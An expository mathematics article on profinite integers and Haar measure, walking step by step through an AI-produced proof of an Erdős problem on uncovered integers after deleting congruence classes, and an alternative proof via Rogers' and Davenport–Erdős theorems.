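GPT-5.2 Pro's proof adds a different amount to each remainder in a residue choice, and these amounts must be consistent. A consistent system of remainders, one for every modulus, is a profinite integer. Every ordinary integer gives such a system, but there are many others. The profinite integers have a countably additive measure that gives each class modulo n the size 1/n, which is impossible on the ordinary integers.

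### Consistent systems of remainders

The remainders of an ordinary integer constrain one another. If an integer leaves 7 on division by 10, it must leave 1 on division by 2 and 2 on division by 5. A profinite integer x consists of a remainder x_n for every positive integer n, with the same constraint that x_n leaves remainder x_m on division by m whenever m divides n. There is no other condition, so the remainders need not all come from a single ordinary integer.

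For example, let z have remainder 0 modulo every power of 2 and remainder 1 modulo every odd number greater than 1. These determine all its other remainders. Any n can be written as 2^r × s with s odd, and by the Chinese remainder theorem exactly one remainder modulo n is divisible by 2^r and congruent to 1 modulo s. For n = 12 = 4 × 3, that remainder is 4.

To check that z is consistent, suppose that m = 2^q × t divides n, where t is odd. Then 2^q divides 2^r and t divides s, so z_n is divisible by 2^q and congruent to 1 modulo t. The only remainder modulo m with both properties is z_m, so z_n reduces to z_m modulo m.

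No ordinary integer has the remainders of z, because only 0 is divisible by every power of 2, and 0 doesn't leave remainder 1 on division by 3. Ordinary integers can still match z for any finite list of moduli. For example, 16 agrees with z modulo every divisor of 240. The numbers 2^(1!), 2^(2!), 2^(3!) and so on approach z, in the sense that for any modulus, all of them from some point on have the same remainder as z. This is clear for powers of 2 and follows from Euler's theorem on powers for odd moduli.

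To add two profinite integers, we add their remainders separately for each modulus. The sums are again consistent. The table shows some remainders of 5, −1, z and z + 5:

| Modulus | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| z + 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 21 |

Two different ordinary integers always give different systems, because they leave different remainders modulo any number larger than the distance between them. For example, 5 and −1 leave the same remainders modulo 2, 3 and 6, but different remainders modulo 12. We can therefore treat the ordinary integers as a subset of the profinite integers.

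Lenstra (2005), in *Profinite Fibonacci numbers*, introduces profinite integers as strings of digits. Every positive integer is a sum of factorials, c_1 × 1! + c_2 × 2! + c_3 × 3! + ..., in which each digit c_i is between 0 and i. For example, 25 = 4! + 1! has the digits 1001, with c_1 on the right. A profinite integer is a string of such digits that may continue forever to the left, and its last k digits determine its remainder modulo (k + 1)!. The string for z ends in 0540220, which stands for 4,096. The string for −1 is ...4321, with every digit as large as possible, so adding 1 makes every digit overflow in turn and leaves only zeros. The ordinary integers are exactly the strings whose digits are eventually all zero, for non-negative integers, or eventually all maximal, for negative ones.

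### Compactness

The digits also arrange the profinite integers in a tree. The root has two branches, one for each value of c_1. Each of these has three branches, one for each value of c_2, and so on. A profinite integer is an infinite path through the tree. In a talk, Nies (2025) likewise describes profinite groups as the paths of a tree with finitely many branches at each point.

The congruence class a (mod n) consists of all profinite integers with the same remainder as a modulo n. The finite branching makes the space compact, so if infinitely many of these classes together contain every profinite integer, then finitely many of them already do.

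To see why, suppose that no finite number of classes from an infinite list covers the space. We keep a point of the tree only if no finite number of these classes covers all the paths through it. We keep the root by assumption, and every kept point has another directly below it, since otherwise finitely many classes would cover all the paths through it. As in the earlier argument with Kőnig's lemma, the kept points contain an infinite path, which is a profinite integer x. If x were in one of the classes, say modulo n, that class would contain every profinite integer that agrees with x modulo n!. It would then cover every path through the point x mod n!, which is impossible because we kept that point. So x lies in none of the classes.

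The ordinary integers do not have this property. The classes modulo 4, 16, 64 and so on in the previous section cover every integer, but no finite number of those classes does. Compactness guarantees that some profinite integer is in none of these classes.

One example is the profinite integer y with remainder 0 modulo every odd number and remainders 3, 11, 43, 171, 683, ... modulo 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024, .... Three times each of these remainders is 1 more than a multiple of its modulus, so y behaves like one third modulo every power of 4. The kth class consists of the numbers that agree with some integer m modulo 4^k, where m is at most k/2 in absolute value. If y were in this class, 4^k would divide 3m − 1. This is impossible because 3m − 1 is not 0 and is smaller than 4^k in absolute value.

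### Haar measure

The Haar measure μ on the profinite integers is the countably additive measure that gives each class modulo n the measure 1/n, so the whole space has measure 1.

The previous section showed that no such measure exists on the ordinary integers. The obstacle disappears in the profinite integers because they are compact. If infinitely many classes cover the space, finitely many of them already do, so the reciprocals of their moduli add up to at least 1. The same argument applies inside any class, and a standard theorem then extends the measure from classes to all sets built from them by countably many unions, intersections and complements.

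Adding a fixed profinite integer t to every member of a set doesn't change the set's measure. The shift sends the class a (mod n) to the class a + t_n (mod n), which has the same modulus and hence the same measure. The measures of the classes determine the measures of all other sets, so the shift preserves those too. This holds even when t, like z, is not an ordinary integer, and GPT-5.2 Pro's proof relies on such shifts.

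Haar measure also gives a meaning to choosing an integer uniformly at random. We choose c_1 from 0 and 1, c_2 from 0, 1 and 2, and so on, each with equal chances and independently of the others. Each sequence of values for the first k digits has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × ... × 1/(k + 1), or 1/(k + 1)!. The result is therefore equally likely to have any remainder modulo (k + 1)!, and so modulo any other positive integer. For example, it is even with probability 1/2 and a multiple of 3 with probability 1/3.

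No such random choice exists on the ordinary integers. Each profinite integer has measure 0, but there are uncountably many, so countable additivity doesn't force their total measure to be 0. The ordinary integers form a countable subset, so a random profinite integer has probability 0 of being one.

### The measure of an uncovered set

For a residue choice a, let F_k(a) be the set of profinite integers in none of the first k chosen classes, and let F(a) be the set of those in none of the chosen classes. The ordinary integers in F_k(a) form U_k(a), and those in F(a) form U(a).

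Whether a profinite integer is in F_k(a) depends only on its remainder modulo L, the least common multiple of the first k moduli. If U_k(a) contains m integers in each period of length L, then F_k(a) consists of m separate classes modulo L, each of measure 1/L. Therefore

> μ(F_k(a)) = m/L = d_k(a).

With the moduli 2, 3 and 5, for example, F_3(a) consists of eight classes modulo 30 and has measure 8/30.

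A set of profinite integers is open if it is a union of finitely or infinitely many classes, and closed if its complement is open. F_k(a) is both, because the other L − m classes make up its complement. Conversely, Demangos and Longhi (2024) show in *Densities on Dedekind domains, completions and Haar measure* that any set that is both open and closed is a finite union of classes with a common modulus. F(a) is always closed, since its complement is the union of all the chosen classes, but it need not be open.

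As k grows, μ(F_k(a)) decreases to μ(F(a)). To prove this, let R_k be the part of the kth class that lies in none of the earlier ones. The pieces R_1, R_2, R_3, ... don't overlap. The first k of them make up the complement of F_k(a), so their measures add up to 1 − μ(F_k(a)). All of them together make up the complement of F(a), so by countable additivity the infinite sum of their measures is 1 − μ(F(a)). An infinite sum is the limit of its finite partial sums, and hence

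> μ(F(a)) = the limit of μ(F_k(a)) = the limit of d_k(a).

In the ordinary integers, the densities of the first k pieces also add up to 1 − d_k(a). The argument fails for the infinite sum because density is not countably additive.

For the moduli 4, 16, 64 and so on with the remainders 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, ..., the pieces together have measure about 0.33331, so F(a) has measure about 0.66669. This is the probability that a random profinite integer is in none of the deleted classes. F(a) contains y but no ordinary integer, since every ordinary integer is in one of the deleted classes. It therefore contains no whole class, because every class contains ordinary integers.

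The compactness argument in the previous section gives a residue choice a with d_k(a) ≥ ε for every k. For this choice, F(a) has measure at least ε, even if it contains no ordinary integers.

The third step of the DeepSeek output amounts to the claim that the ordinary integers in F(a) have density μ(F(a)). Torsten Ekedahl published an equivalent mistake, a proposition that the integers in any open set have density equal to the set's measure. Taking complements gives the same claim for closed sets. Demangos and Longhi refute the proposition with the powers-of-4 construction, replacing 4 with a larger number to make the measure of the open set as small as they like. They also show that a theorem Ekedahl deduced from the proposition is false.

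### When density and measure agree

According to Demangos and Longhi, several mathematicians independently thought of measuring a set X of ordinary integers by the Haar measure of its closure, apparently without knowing of most of the earlier work. The closure of X consists of the profinite integers x such that, for every positive integer n, some member of X has the same remainder as x modulo n.

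The upper density of any set X of integers is at most the measure of its closure. Let X_n be the set of all integers congruent modulo n to some member of X. If the members of X leave h different remainders modulo n, then X_n has density h/n. Since X_n contains X, the upper density of X is at most h/n. As n runs through the factorials, h/n decreases to the measure of the closure.

The primes illustrate this bound. Modulo 30, they leave only the remainders 2, 3 and 5 and the eight remainders that share no prime factor with 30, so their upper density is at most 11/30. Modulo 210 the bound is 52/210, and it tends to 0 as we include more primes in the modulus. The closure of the primes therefore has measure 0, so the primes have density 0. Demangos and Longhi use the same principle to show that, for any fixed k, the integers with at most k distinct prime factors have density 0.

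When the moduli are all powers of a single prime p, *Counting and Hausdorff measures for integers and p-adic integers* (2024) gives a stronger bound. The upper Banach density of the ordinary integers in a closed set of p-adic integers is at most the set's measure. This density is the largest share those integers take up in arbitrarily long stretches anywhere on the number line.

The interior of a closed set F also gives a lower bound. It is the union of the classes contained in F, and the integers in those classes contribute their full density, so the lower density of the integers in F is at least the measure of the interior. *Almost Periodic Measures and Meyer Sets* (2015) proves both bounds for model sets, which consist of the points of a lattice whose images in a second space lie in a chosen window. Here the lattice is the ordinary integers, the second space is the profinite integers and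 the window is F.

When the boundary of F (the part outside its interior) has measure 0, the two bounds are equal, so the density equals the measure. For the powers of 4, the interior of F(a) is empty, so the bounds are 0 and about 2/3, and the density is 0. *On pattern entropy of weak model sets* (2014) points out that the density need not equal either bound in general, because one can enlarge the window with points that don't correspond to any lattice point. F(a) consists entirely of such points. *On weak model sets of extremal density* (2015) studies the sets whose density equals the upper bound.

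The density of the squarefree integers equals the measure of their closure, even though that closure has an empty interior. Demangos and Longhi explain this with a criterion. The density of X exists and equals the measure of its closure if and only if the upper density of X_n \ X tends to 0 as n runs through the factorials. This follows because X_n has a density, so the lower density of X equals that density minus the upper density of X_n \ X.

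For the squarefree integers and n = k!, every integer in the excess is divisible by p² for some prime p. This p² can't divide k!, since then no squarefree integer would agree with the integer modulo k!, so p is greater than k/2. The upper density of the excess is at most the sum of 1/p² over the primes greater than k/2, which tends to 0 as k grows. The closure of the squarefree integers therefore has measure 6/π², which is also their density.

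Other sets have a closure whose measure is much larger than their density. The numbers n! + n, which begin 2, 4, 9, 28, 125, have density 0, but they leave every remainder modulo every m, because n! + n agrees with n modulo m once n is at least m. Their closure is therefore the whole space, which has measure 1. The integers that begin with the digit 1 also have the whole space as their closure, although they have no density. An uncovered set U(a) is always closed in the integers, meaning that it contains every ordinary integer in its closure, but neither of these two sets is.

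Closed sets can fail in the same way. Demangos and Longhi write that it would be interesting to have a closed set of integers whose density exists but differs from the measure of its closure. The set F(a) for the powers of 4 leads to an example. The example consists of integers chosen in turn for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, one from each class modulo k! that contains a member of F(a), with each integer more than twice the previous one. This growth gives the set density 0. The chosen integers approximate every member of F(a), so their closure has measure at least 2/3. The closure adds only members of F(a), and F(a) contains no ordinary integers, so the chosen set is closed among the integers.

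For the zero choice, the Davenport–Erdős theorem implies that U(0) has upper density μ(F(0)) for every list of moduli. Demangos and Longhi interpret the theorem as an equality between a density and a measure. The lower density of U(0) can be smaller, since Abram Besicovitch constructed a list of moduli whose multiples have no density.

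## GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, step by step

The proof first shows that, under the hypothesis, F(a) has Haar measure 0 for every residue choice a. Since d_k(a) decreases to the measure of F(a), d_k(a) tends to 0 for each fixed a. A compactness argument then shows that, for any ε > 0, there is a single k for which d_k(a) < ε for all residue choices a.

According to Okonkwo's *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, GPT-5.2 Pro used Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, a result about long-run averages, for the first part. The more elementary reverse Fatou lemma is enough, and the proof below uses it. The version with Birkhoff's theorem comes later in this section.

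### The five steps

Suppose that a list of moduli satisfies the hypothesis, so that U(a) has density 0 for every residue choice a.

1. Fix a residue choice a and let δ be the measure of F(a). Suppose, for contradiction, that δ > 0.
2. Take any profinite integer x, and let a' be the residue choice with a'_i = a_i − x (mod n_i). An integer m is in U(a') exactly when x + m is in F(a), because m ≡ a_i − x (mod n_i) means the same as x + m ≡ a_i (mod n_i). Since the hypothesis covers every residue choice, U(a') has density 0.
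3. Let A_N(x) be the share of the integers m from 1 to N for which x + m is in F(a). For each m, the profinite integers x with x + m in F(a) form a shifted copy of F(a), which has measure δ. The average of A_N(x) over all x is therefore δ, whatever N is.
4. Let A(x) be the largest value that A_1(x), A_2(x), A_3(x), ... keep coming arbitrarily close to. By the reverse Fatou lemma, the average of A(x) over all x is at least δ, so A(x) is at least δ for some x. By step 2, A(x) is the upper density of U(a'). This contradicts the hypothesis, so δ = 0.
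5. Hence d_k(a) decreases to 0 for every a. Each d_k is a continuous function on the compact space of residue choices, so by Dini's theorem the convergence is uniform. For every ε > 0 there is a k with d_k(a) < ε for every a.

The averages here weight the profinite integers by Haar measure, so they are integrals with respect to μ.

### Shifting the classes

Take the moduli 2 and 4 as an example of the shift in step 2. Starting from the zero choice (0, 0), a profinite integer x with remainder 0, 1, 2 or 3 modulo 4 gives the choices (0, 0), (1, 3), (0, 2) or (1, 1), respectively. In each, the class modulo 4 lies inside the class modulo 2, so half of the integers remain. No shift gives (0, 1), which leaves only a quarter, because x would have to be even and also have remainder 3 modulo 4.

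In general, F_k(a') is F_k(a) shifted by −x. Haar measure doesn't change under shifts, so d_k(a') = d_k(a) for every k. The shift can only affect how many ordinary integers remain after all the classes are removed.

If x is an ordinary integer t, then U(a') is U(a) shifted by −t, so the two sets have the same upper density.

For other values of x, the profinite integers x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, ... need not include any ordinary integers, and many of them can lie in F(a) even when no ordinary integer does. By Step 2, each point x + m in F(a) corresponds to an ordinary integer m that the shifted classes leave uncovered.

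### From an average to a single shift

We can check step 3 most easily on a finite example, by deleting the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 and counting the survivors among the six integers after a starting point x. As x runs through one period of 30, twelve starting points give one survivor and eighteen give two. The average is 48/30 = 1.6 survivors out of six, or 4/15, which is the density of the whole set of survivors. The windows of six integers overlap heavily, but the average still equals the density because each of the six positions contains a survivor for exactly 8 of the 30 starting points.

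For the infinite list, the average of A_N(x) is δ for every N. This alone doesn't give an x for which A_N(x) stays large, since the x with large values could change with N. The reverse Fatou lemma rules out the possibility that A_N(x) tends to 0 for every x. It concerns functions f_1, f_2, f_3, ... on a space of total measure 1, and it requires that their values all lie between 0 and 1. Writing limsup for the largest value that a sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to, the lemma is

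> average of (limsup f_N) ≥ limsup of (average of f_N).

The shares A_N(x) satisfy the requirement because they are fractions of N integers. They also have well-defined averages, because F(a) is a closed set and A_N(x) is the fraction of N shifted copies of F(a) that contain x.

To prove the lemma for A_N, let g_M(x) be the least upper bound of the values A_N(x) with N ≥ M. Since g_M(x) is at least A_M(x), its average is at least δ. As M grows, g_M(x) decreases to A(x). Now take any η > 0 and consider the set of x where g_M(x) exceeds A(x) by more than η. This set shrinks as M grows, and no x stays in it for every M, so by countable additivity its measure tends to 0. On this set g_M(x) exceeds A(x) by at most 1, because all the values lie between 0 and 1, and elsewhere by at most η. The average of g_M therefore exceeds the average of A by at most η plus the measure of this set, which tends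 to 0. Since the average of g_M is always at least δ and η was arbitrary, the average of A is at least δ.

Without an upper bound on the functions, the lemma is false. Let f_N be N! on the multiples of N! and 0 elsewhere. The multiples of N! have measure 1/N!, so every f_N has average 1. But a profinite integer other than 0 is a multiple of N! for only finitely many N, so f_N(x) tends to 0 for every x except 0, and the limit has average 0. The average of f_N stays at 1 because its value on the multiples of N! grows as their measure shrinks. A_N(x) can't grow this way because it never exceeds 1.

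Almost every profinite shift gives upper density exactly δ. For any x, U(a') lies inside U_k(a'), which has density d_k(a') = d_k(a). Letting k grow shows that the upper density A(x) is at most δ for every x. If A(x) were below δ on a set of positive measure, its average would also be below δ, which the lemma excludes. So A(x) = δ except on a set of measure 0. This exceptional set can contain every ordinary integer, since the integers together have measure 0.

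### The moduli 4, 16, 64, ...

The counterexample to the DeepSeek argument used the moduli 4, 16, 64 and so on with the remainders 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, .... For this choice, U(a) is empty but F(a) has measure about 0.66669. These moduli don't satisfy the hypothesis, so steps 2 to 4 lead to no contradiction. Instead, the steps give a shifted choice of residues for which the uncovered integers have upper density about 0.66669.

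The profinite integer y from the previous section, which behaves like one third modulo every power of 4, is a shift that works. Subtracting its remainders from the original ones gives the new classes:

| Modulus | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original remainder | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Remainder of y | 3 | 11 | 43 | 171 | 683 | 2,731 |
| Shifted remainder | 1 | 6 | 20 | 87 | 339 | 1,368 |

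The original classes delete all the small integers one at a time, since each class contains an integer very close to 0. The shifted remainder modulo 4^k is (4^k − 1)/3 + a_k, where a_k is the original remainder and |a_k| ≤ k/2. The smallest positive integer in the shifted class is therefore about a third of the modulus. For example, the shifted class modulo 4,096 deletes no positive integer below 1,368.

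Deleting all the shifted classes leaves six integers up to 10, namely 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 10. It leaves 66 up to 100, 666 up to 1,000 and 6,666 up to 10,000, whereas deleting the original classes leaves none.

For this shift, the density of U(a') exists and equals the measure of F(a). A class modulo 4^k contains at most N/4^k + 1 of the integers from 1 to N. The extra 1 for each class was enough to delete everything in the original list, but in the shifted list a class contributes nothing until N reaches about a third of its modulus. The number of contributing classes therefore grows only like the logarithm of N, and the total of their extra 1s, divided by N, tends to 0. So the classes after the Kth remove a density of at most 1/4^(K+1) + 1/4^(K+2) + ..., which tends to 0 as K grows, and the density of U(a') is the limit of d_k(a).

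Shifting by a profinite integer that isn't an ordinary integer can still fail. The profinite integer z from the previous section is an example. Only remainders modulo powers of 4 matter for this list, and those of z are all 0, so shifting by z leaves all the classes where they were and every integer is still deleted.

The zero choice also leaves a set of positive density for these moduli, but no shift of a produces it. For the first two remainders to become 0, x would need remainder 0 modulo 4 and remainder 1 modulo 16, which is impossible.

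### One stage for every residue choice

After step 4, we know that d_k(a) tends to 0 for every residue choice a, but the k needed to bring it below a given ε may depend on a. Dini's theorem removes this dependence. If continuous functions on a compact space decrease at every point to a continuous limit, then they converge uniformly, meaning that for each ε, a single k brings them within ε of the limit at every point.

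Two residue choices are close if they agree on a long initial stretch of remainders. Each d_k is continuous because d_k(a) depends only on the first k remainders.

The proof of Dini's theorem in this setting takes a few lines. Fix ε > 0. For each residue choice a, pick a stage k(a) at which the density left is below ε. Let V(a) be the set of all residue choices that share the first k(a) remainders with a. Every b in V(a) also leaves density below ε at stage k(a). The sets V(a) together contain every residue choice, since each a is in its own V(a). By compactness, finitely many of them already contain every residue choice. Let K be the largest of the corresponding finitely many stages k(a). Any residue choice b lies in one of these sets V(a), and deleting more classes never increases the density left, so

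> d_K(b) ≤ d_{k(a)}(b) < ε.

K is therefore a uniform bound for ε.

The DeepSeek output used the same compactness to find one residue choice that was bad at every stage. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof instead starts from the fact that no such choice exists.

The proof also needs the densities to decrease. Suppose instead that e_k(a) equals 1 if the kth remainder of a is its first nonzero remainder, and 0 otherwise. For a fixed a, at most one k gives the value 1, so e_k(a) tends to 0. Each e_k is continuous because it depends on only k remainders. But for every k, some residue choice a has e_k(a) = 1, so no single k makes e_k(a) small for all a. The last line of the proof fails for these functions because a small value at stage k(a) does not guarantee a small value at the later stage K.

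### The version with Birkhoff's theorem

George David Birkhoff published his ergodic theorem in 1931. It applies to a map T that moves the points of a space of total measure 1 without changing the measure of any set. Such a map is ergodic if the only sets it maps exactly onto themselves have measure 0 or 1. The theorem implies that if T is ergodic, then for any measurable set F and almost every starting point x, the share of the first N points T(x), T(T(x)), T(T(T(x))), ... that lie in F tends to the measure of F as N grows.

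In GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, the space is the profinite integers and the map adds 1. Applying the map repeatedly to x gives x + 1, x + 2, x + 3 and so on, so A_N(x) is the share of the first N of these points that lie in F(a).

To see that adding 1 is ergodic, suppose that it maps a set E onto itself. For any modulus n, adding 1 moves the part of E in each congruence class onto the part of E in the next class. All n classes therefore contain equal amounts of E, and each contains μ(E)/n, which is the measure of E times the measure of the class. This means that E is independent of every congruence class in the probabilistic sense. The measures of the classes determine the measure of every set built from them, so E is also independent of every such set, including itself. Therefore μ(E) = μ(E) × μ(E), so μ(E) is 0 or 1.

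Adding 2 is not ergodic, because it maps the set of even profinite integers, which has measure 1/2, onto itself. A point that starts at an even number never visits an odd one, so the long-run fraction of time it spends at odd numbers is 0 instead of 1/2.

Birkhoff's theorem combines steps 3 and 4 into one. For almost every x, the shares A_N(x) converge to δ, so U(a') has density δ. If δ were positive, any such x would contradict the hypothesis.

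This is more than the proof requires. The reverse Fatou lemma gives an x for which U(a') has upper density at least δ, which already contradicts the hypothesis. By Birkhoff's theorem, the lower density is also δ for almost every x, so the shares converge.

Okonkwo reports that Terence Tao rewrote the argument in combinatorial language and replaced Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality. In the form that suits this problem, E is a set of small measure η, and a point x is bad if, for some N, more than a fraction λ of the points x + 1, ..., x + N lie in E. The inequality bounds the measure of the set of bad points by η/λ.

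The reason is a selection argument. Go along the points x, x + 1, x + 2, ... in order, and whenever you reach a bad one, mark off the stretch that makes it bad and continue from the end of that stretch. The marked stretches don't overlap, and each contains at least as many points as the bad points it accounts for. More than a share λ of every marked stretch lies in E. If the bad points had measure greater than η/λ, then E would have to have measure greater than η. (One first limits the length of the stretches and then lets the limit grow.)

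To apply the inequality, let E be the part of F_K(a) that the classes after the Kth remove. Its measure is d_K(a) − δ, which tends to 0 as K grows. Take λ = δ/2 and choose K so that E has measure less than δ/2. Then some x is not bad. For any such x, the later classes remove at most a share δ/2 of the integers from 1 to N for every N, while the first K classes leave a share that tends to d_K(a), which is at least δ. So U(a') has lower density at least δ/2.

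For the moduli 4, 16, 64, ..., K = 1 suffices. The first class leaves density 3/4, and the later ones reduce this to about 0.66669, so E has measure just under 1/12. With λ = 1/3, the bad points have measure less than 1/4, so more than three quarters of all profinite shifts leave a set of lower density at least 3/4 − 1/3 = 5/12. This bound is weaker than the density of 0.66669 that Birkhoff's theorem gives for almost every shift, but any positive bound is enough.

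### Birkhoff or Fatou

According to Okonkwo, the proof archived on the *Erdős Problems* site uses Haar measure and the pointwise ergodic theorem (also called Birkhoff's theorem). This agrees with Tao's comments in the site's discussion thread, where he wrote that the key ingredient was some version of either Birkhoff's theorem or the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, and that Erdős and Graham did not regularly use either. In Okonkwo's account, Fatou's lemma comes up only afterwards, when GPT-5.2 Pro rechecks the proof.

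Tao also called the argument a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, and said that it relied more heavily on Birkhoff's theorem than such arguments usually do. Moreira's *Ergodic Ramsey Theory* (2021) describes this principle as the main link between dynamical systems and combinatorics. Hillel Furstenberg introduced it to give a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, which says that every set of integers with positive upper density contains arithmetic progressions of any finite length. He started with a set of integers and built a space with a measure-preserving map, in which a set of positive measure reflects the patterns in the original set. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof goes in the opposite direction, starting with a known space and map and turning a set of positive measure into a set of integers with positive density.

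### The step that raised doubts

Another researcher repeatedly had GPT-5.2 Pro check the proof for mistakes. Okonkwo writes that the model flagged only one gap, in the second step, and suggested avoiding it with Fatou's lemma. The gap was presumably in passing from the densities of the sets U(a') to the measure of F(a), since the lemma can replace Birkhoff's theorem there.

Tao objected that the suggested repair used the lemma in the wrong direction. He had just taught graduate measure theory and had seen the same mistake many times. In its usual form, Fatou's lemma concerns functions that are never negative. Writing liminf for the smallest value that a sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to, it is

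> average of (liminf f_N) ≤ liminf of (average of f_N).

If we apply this to the uncovered shares A_N(x), the left-hand side is the average lower density of the sets U(a') and the right-hand side is δ, so the average is at most δ. This doesn't help, because the hypothesis makes all these lower densities 0, and 0 is at most δ whether or not δ is positive.

The inequality can be strict even for simple functions. For even N, let f_N equal 1 on the even profinite integers and 0 on the odd ones, and for odd N, swap these values. Every f_N has average 1/2, but at each x the values alternate between 0 and 1, so the liminf is 0 and the limsup is 1. Reversing the usual inequality would therefore give the false result that 0 is at least 1/2.

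The suggested repair turned out to apply the lemma to the complement, where the direction is right. Let C_N(x) = 1 − A_N(x) be the share of the integers from 1 to N that the shifted classes cover. Its average is 1 − δ for every N. By the hypothesis, U(a') has density 0 for every x, so C_N(x) tends to 1 for every x, and the left-hand side of Fatou's lemma is 1. The lemma therefore gives

> 1 ≤ 1 − δ,

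so δ = 0. This is the same argument as step 4, since subtracting a sequence from 1 exchanges its liminf and limsup.

The original step with Birkhoff's theorem also holds. The theorem applies because F(a) is closed and adding 1 is an ergodic map that preserves Haar measure. It shows that the shares converge to δ for almost every starting point x. The proof can use any such x, because the hypothesis covers the residue choice that each x produces. It cannot use x = 0 in general to conclude that U(a) itself has density δ, because the shares do not converge to δ from x = 0 for the moduli 4, 16, 64, ....

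## The proof from two older theorems

Soon after GPT-5.2 Pro's proof appeared, a commenter with the username KoishiChan pointed out on the problem's forum page that Rogers' theorem reduces problem #281 to a known result about multiples. Terence Tao followed the references and found that result in a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős himself. The argument has two steps:

1. The hypothesis gives U(0) density 0. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, d_k(0) therefore tends to 0 as k grows.
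2. By Rogers' theorem, d_k(a) ≤ d_k(0) for every k and every residue choice a.

Given ε > 0, choose k so that d_k(0) < ε. Then d_k(a) < ε for every a, so this k is a uniform bound.

The 1936 Davenport–Erdős theorem shows that the densities for the finite stages converge to the density for the infinite list, but only when every remainder is zero. Rogers' theorem then extends the resulting bound to all other choices of remainders at the same k, so the argument doesn't use compactness. The 1936 theorem alone doesn't solve the problem, because it gives no bound on d_k(a) for those other choices. Some readers on Hacker News were therefore not quite right to conclude that Erdős had published the solution 90 years earlier.

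### Why the zero choice leaves the most

Suppose we choose one congruence class for each modulus in a finite list n_1, ..., n_k. By Rogers' theorem, the classes together cover the smallest share of the integers, and so leave the largest share uncovered, when each class consists of the multiples of its modulus.

This is easy to see for two moduli. Two classes a_1 (mod n_1) and a_2 (mod n_2) either share no member or overlap in exactly one class modulo the least common multiple of n_1 and n_2. The multiples of n_1 and the multiples of n_2 always overlap, since both sets contain 0, so they have the largest possible overlap and together cover the least. Kucheriaviy points out that the same reasoning works for two subgroups of any commutative group, provided that their intersection has finitely many shifted copies.

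With three classes, we have to subtract the overlaps between pairs and then add back any part common to all three. An example from Kucheriaviy shows that the zero position can then cover more than a shifted one. The example uses the nine pairs (x, y) of remainders modulo 3, arranged in a square. The lines x = 0, y = 0 and x = y all pass through (0, 0) and together cover seven of the nine pairs. If we move the third line to x = y + 1, the lines cross at three different points and cover only six. So the proof of Rogers' theorem has to use a property of the integers that this square lacks.

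It relies on nesting. Suppose first that all the moduli are powers of the same prime, such as 2, 4 and 8. Every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4, and every multiple of 4 is a multiple of 2. If the remainders are all zero, the three classes together cover only the even integers, which are half of all integers. With any other remainders, the class modulo 2 still covers half, and the other two classes can only add to that. The three lines in the square are not nested in this way.

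For general moduli, let L be the least common multiple of n_1, ..., n_k, and factor L into powers of different primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a remainder modulo L corresponds to one remainder modulo each of these prime powers, which we can think of as its coordinates. A class modulo n_i restricts each coordinate separately. For example, an integer is in 7 (mod 12) exactly when it leaves remainder 3 modulo 4 and remainder 1 modulo 3.

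We now set the remainders to 0 one prime at a time. For a prime p that divides L, let q_i be the highest power of p that divides n_i. We replace each a_i by the remainder modulo n_i that is 0 modulo q_i and agrees with a_i modulo n_i/q_i. This never increases the number of remainders modulo L that the classes cover.

Remainders modulo L that agree in every coordinate except the one for p form a row, with one entry for each value of the p-coordinate. Some of the k classes miss the row because its fixed coordinates violate their conditions. They still miss it after the replacement, which changes only conditions on the p-coordinate. Each of the other classes covers the entries whose p-coordinate lies in one class modulo some power of p (possibly p⁰ = 1, which gives the whole row). Before the replacement, these classes together cover at least as many entries as the largest of them. Afterward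 they are nested, so together they cover exactly as many as the largest, whose size has not changed. The number of covered entries in each row therefore stays the same or falls.

Adding up the rows shows that the total doesn't increase. Once we have done this for every prime that divides L, all the remainders are 0, which proves the theorem.

The moduli 6, 10 and 15 show the process at work. The classes 0 (mod 6), 1 (mod 10) and 7 (mod 15) have no members in common, so they remove 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 of every 30 integers and leave 2/3. Setting the coordinates to 0 for the primes 2, 3 and 5 in turn gives:

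| Coordinates set to 0 | Class mod 6 | Class mod 10 | Class mod 15 | Removed from 30 | Density left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7/10 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 11/15 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11/15 |

The first step reduces the number of removed integers in only one row. That row contains 6 and 21, the two integers up to 30 that leave remainder 0 modulo 3 and remainder 1 modulo 5. Before the step, 0 (mod 6) removes 6 and 1 (mod 10) removes 21. After it, 0 (mod 6) and 6 (mod 10) both remove 6, so 21 remains. The last step changes which integers the classes remove, but not how many.

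Changing one coordinate at a time proves the lemma. Kucheriaviy's written argument instead handles all the primes at once by multiplying the sizes of the unions in the separate coordinates, and that formula is false. The multiples of 6, 10 and 15 are a counterexample. The multiples of 15 include both remainders modulo 2, the multiples of 10 include all three remainders modulo 3, and the multiples of 6 include all five remainders modulo 5. The formula therefore gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, but the three sets together cover only 8 of every 30 integers.

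Kucheriaviy's main result is that an order, which is a certain kind of number system, has an analogue of Rogers' theorem exactly when all its nonzero ideals factor uniquely into prime ideals. An ideal is the analogue of the set of multiples of a number. Unique factorization fails in the order of numbers a + 2bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Kucheriaviy gives three ideals in this order that behave like the three lines in the square. Together they cover half of the order, but a shift of one of them reduces the coverage to three eighths.

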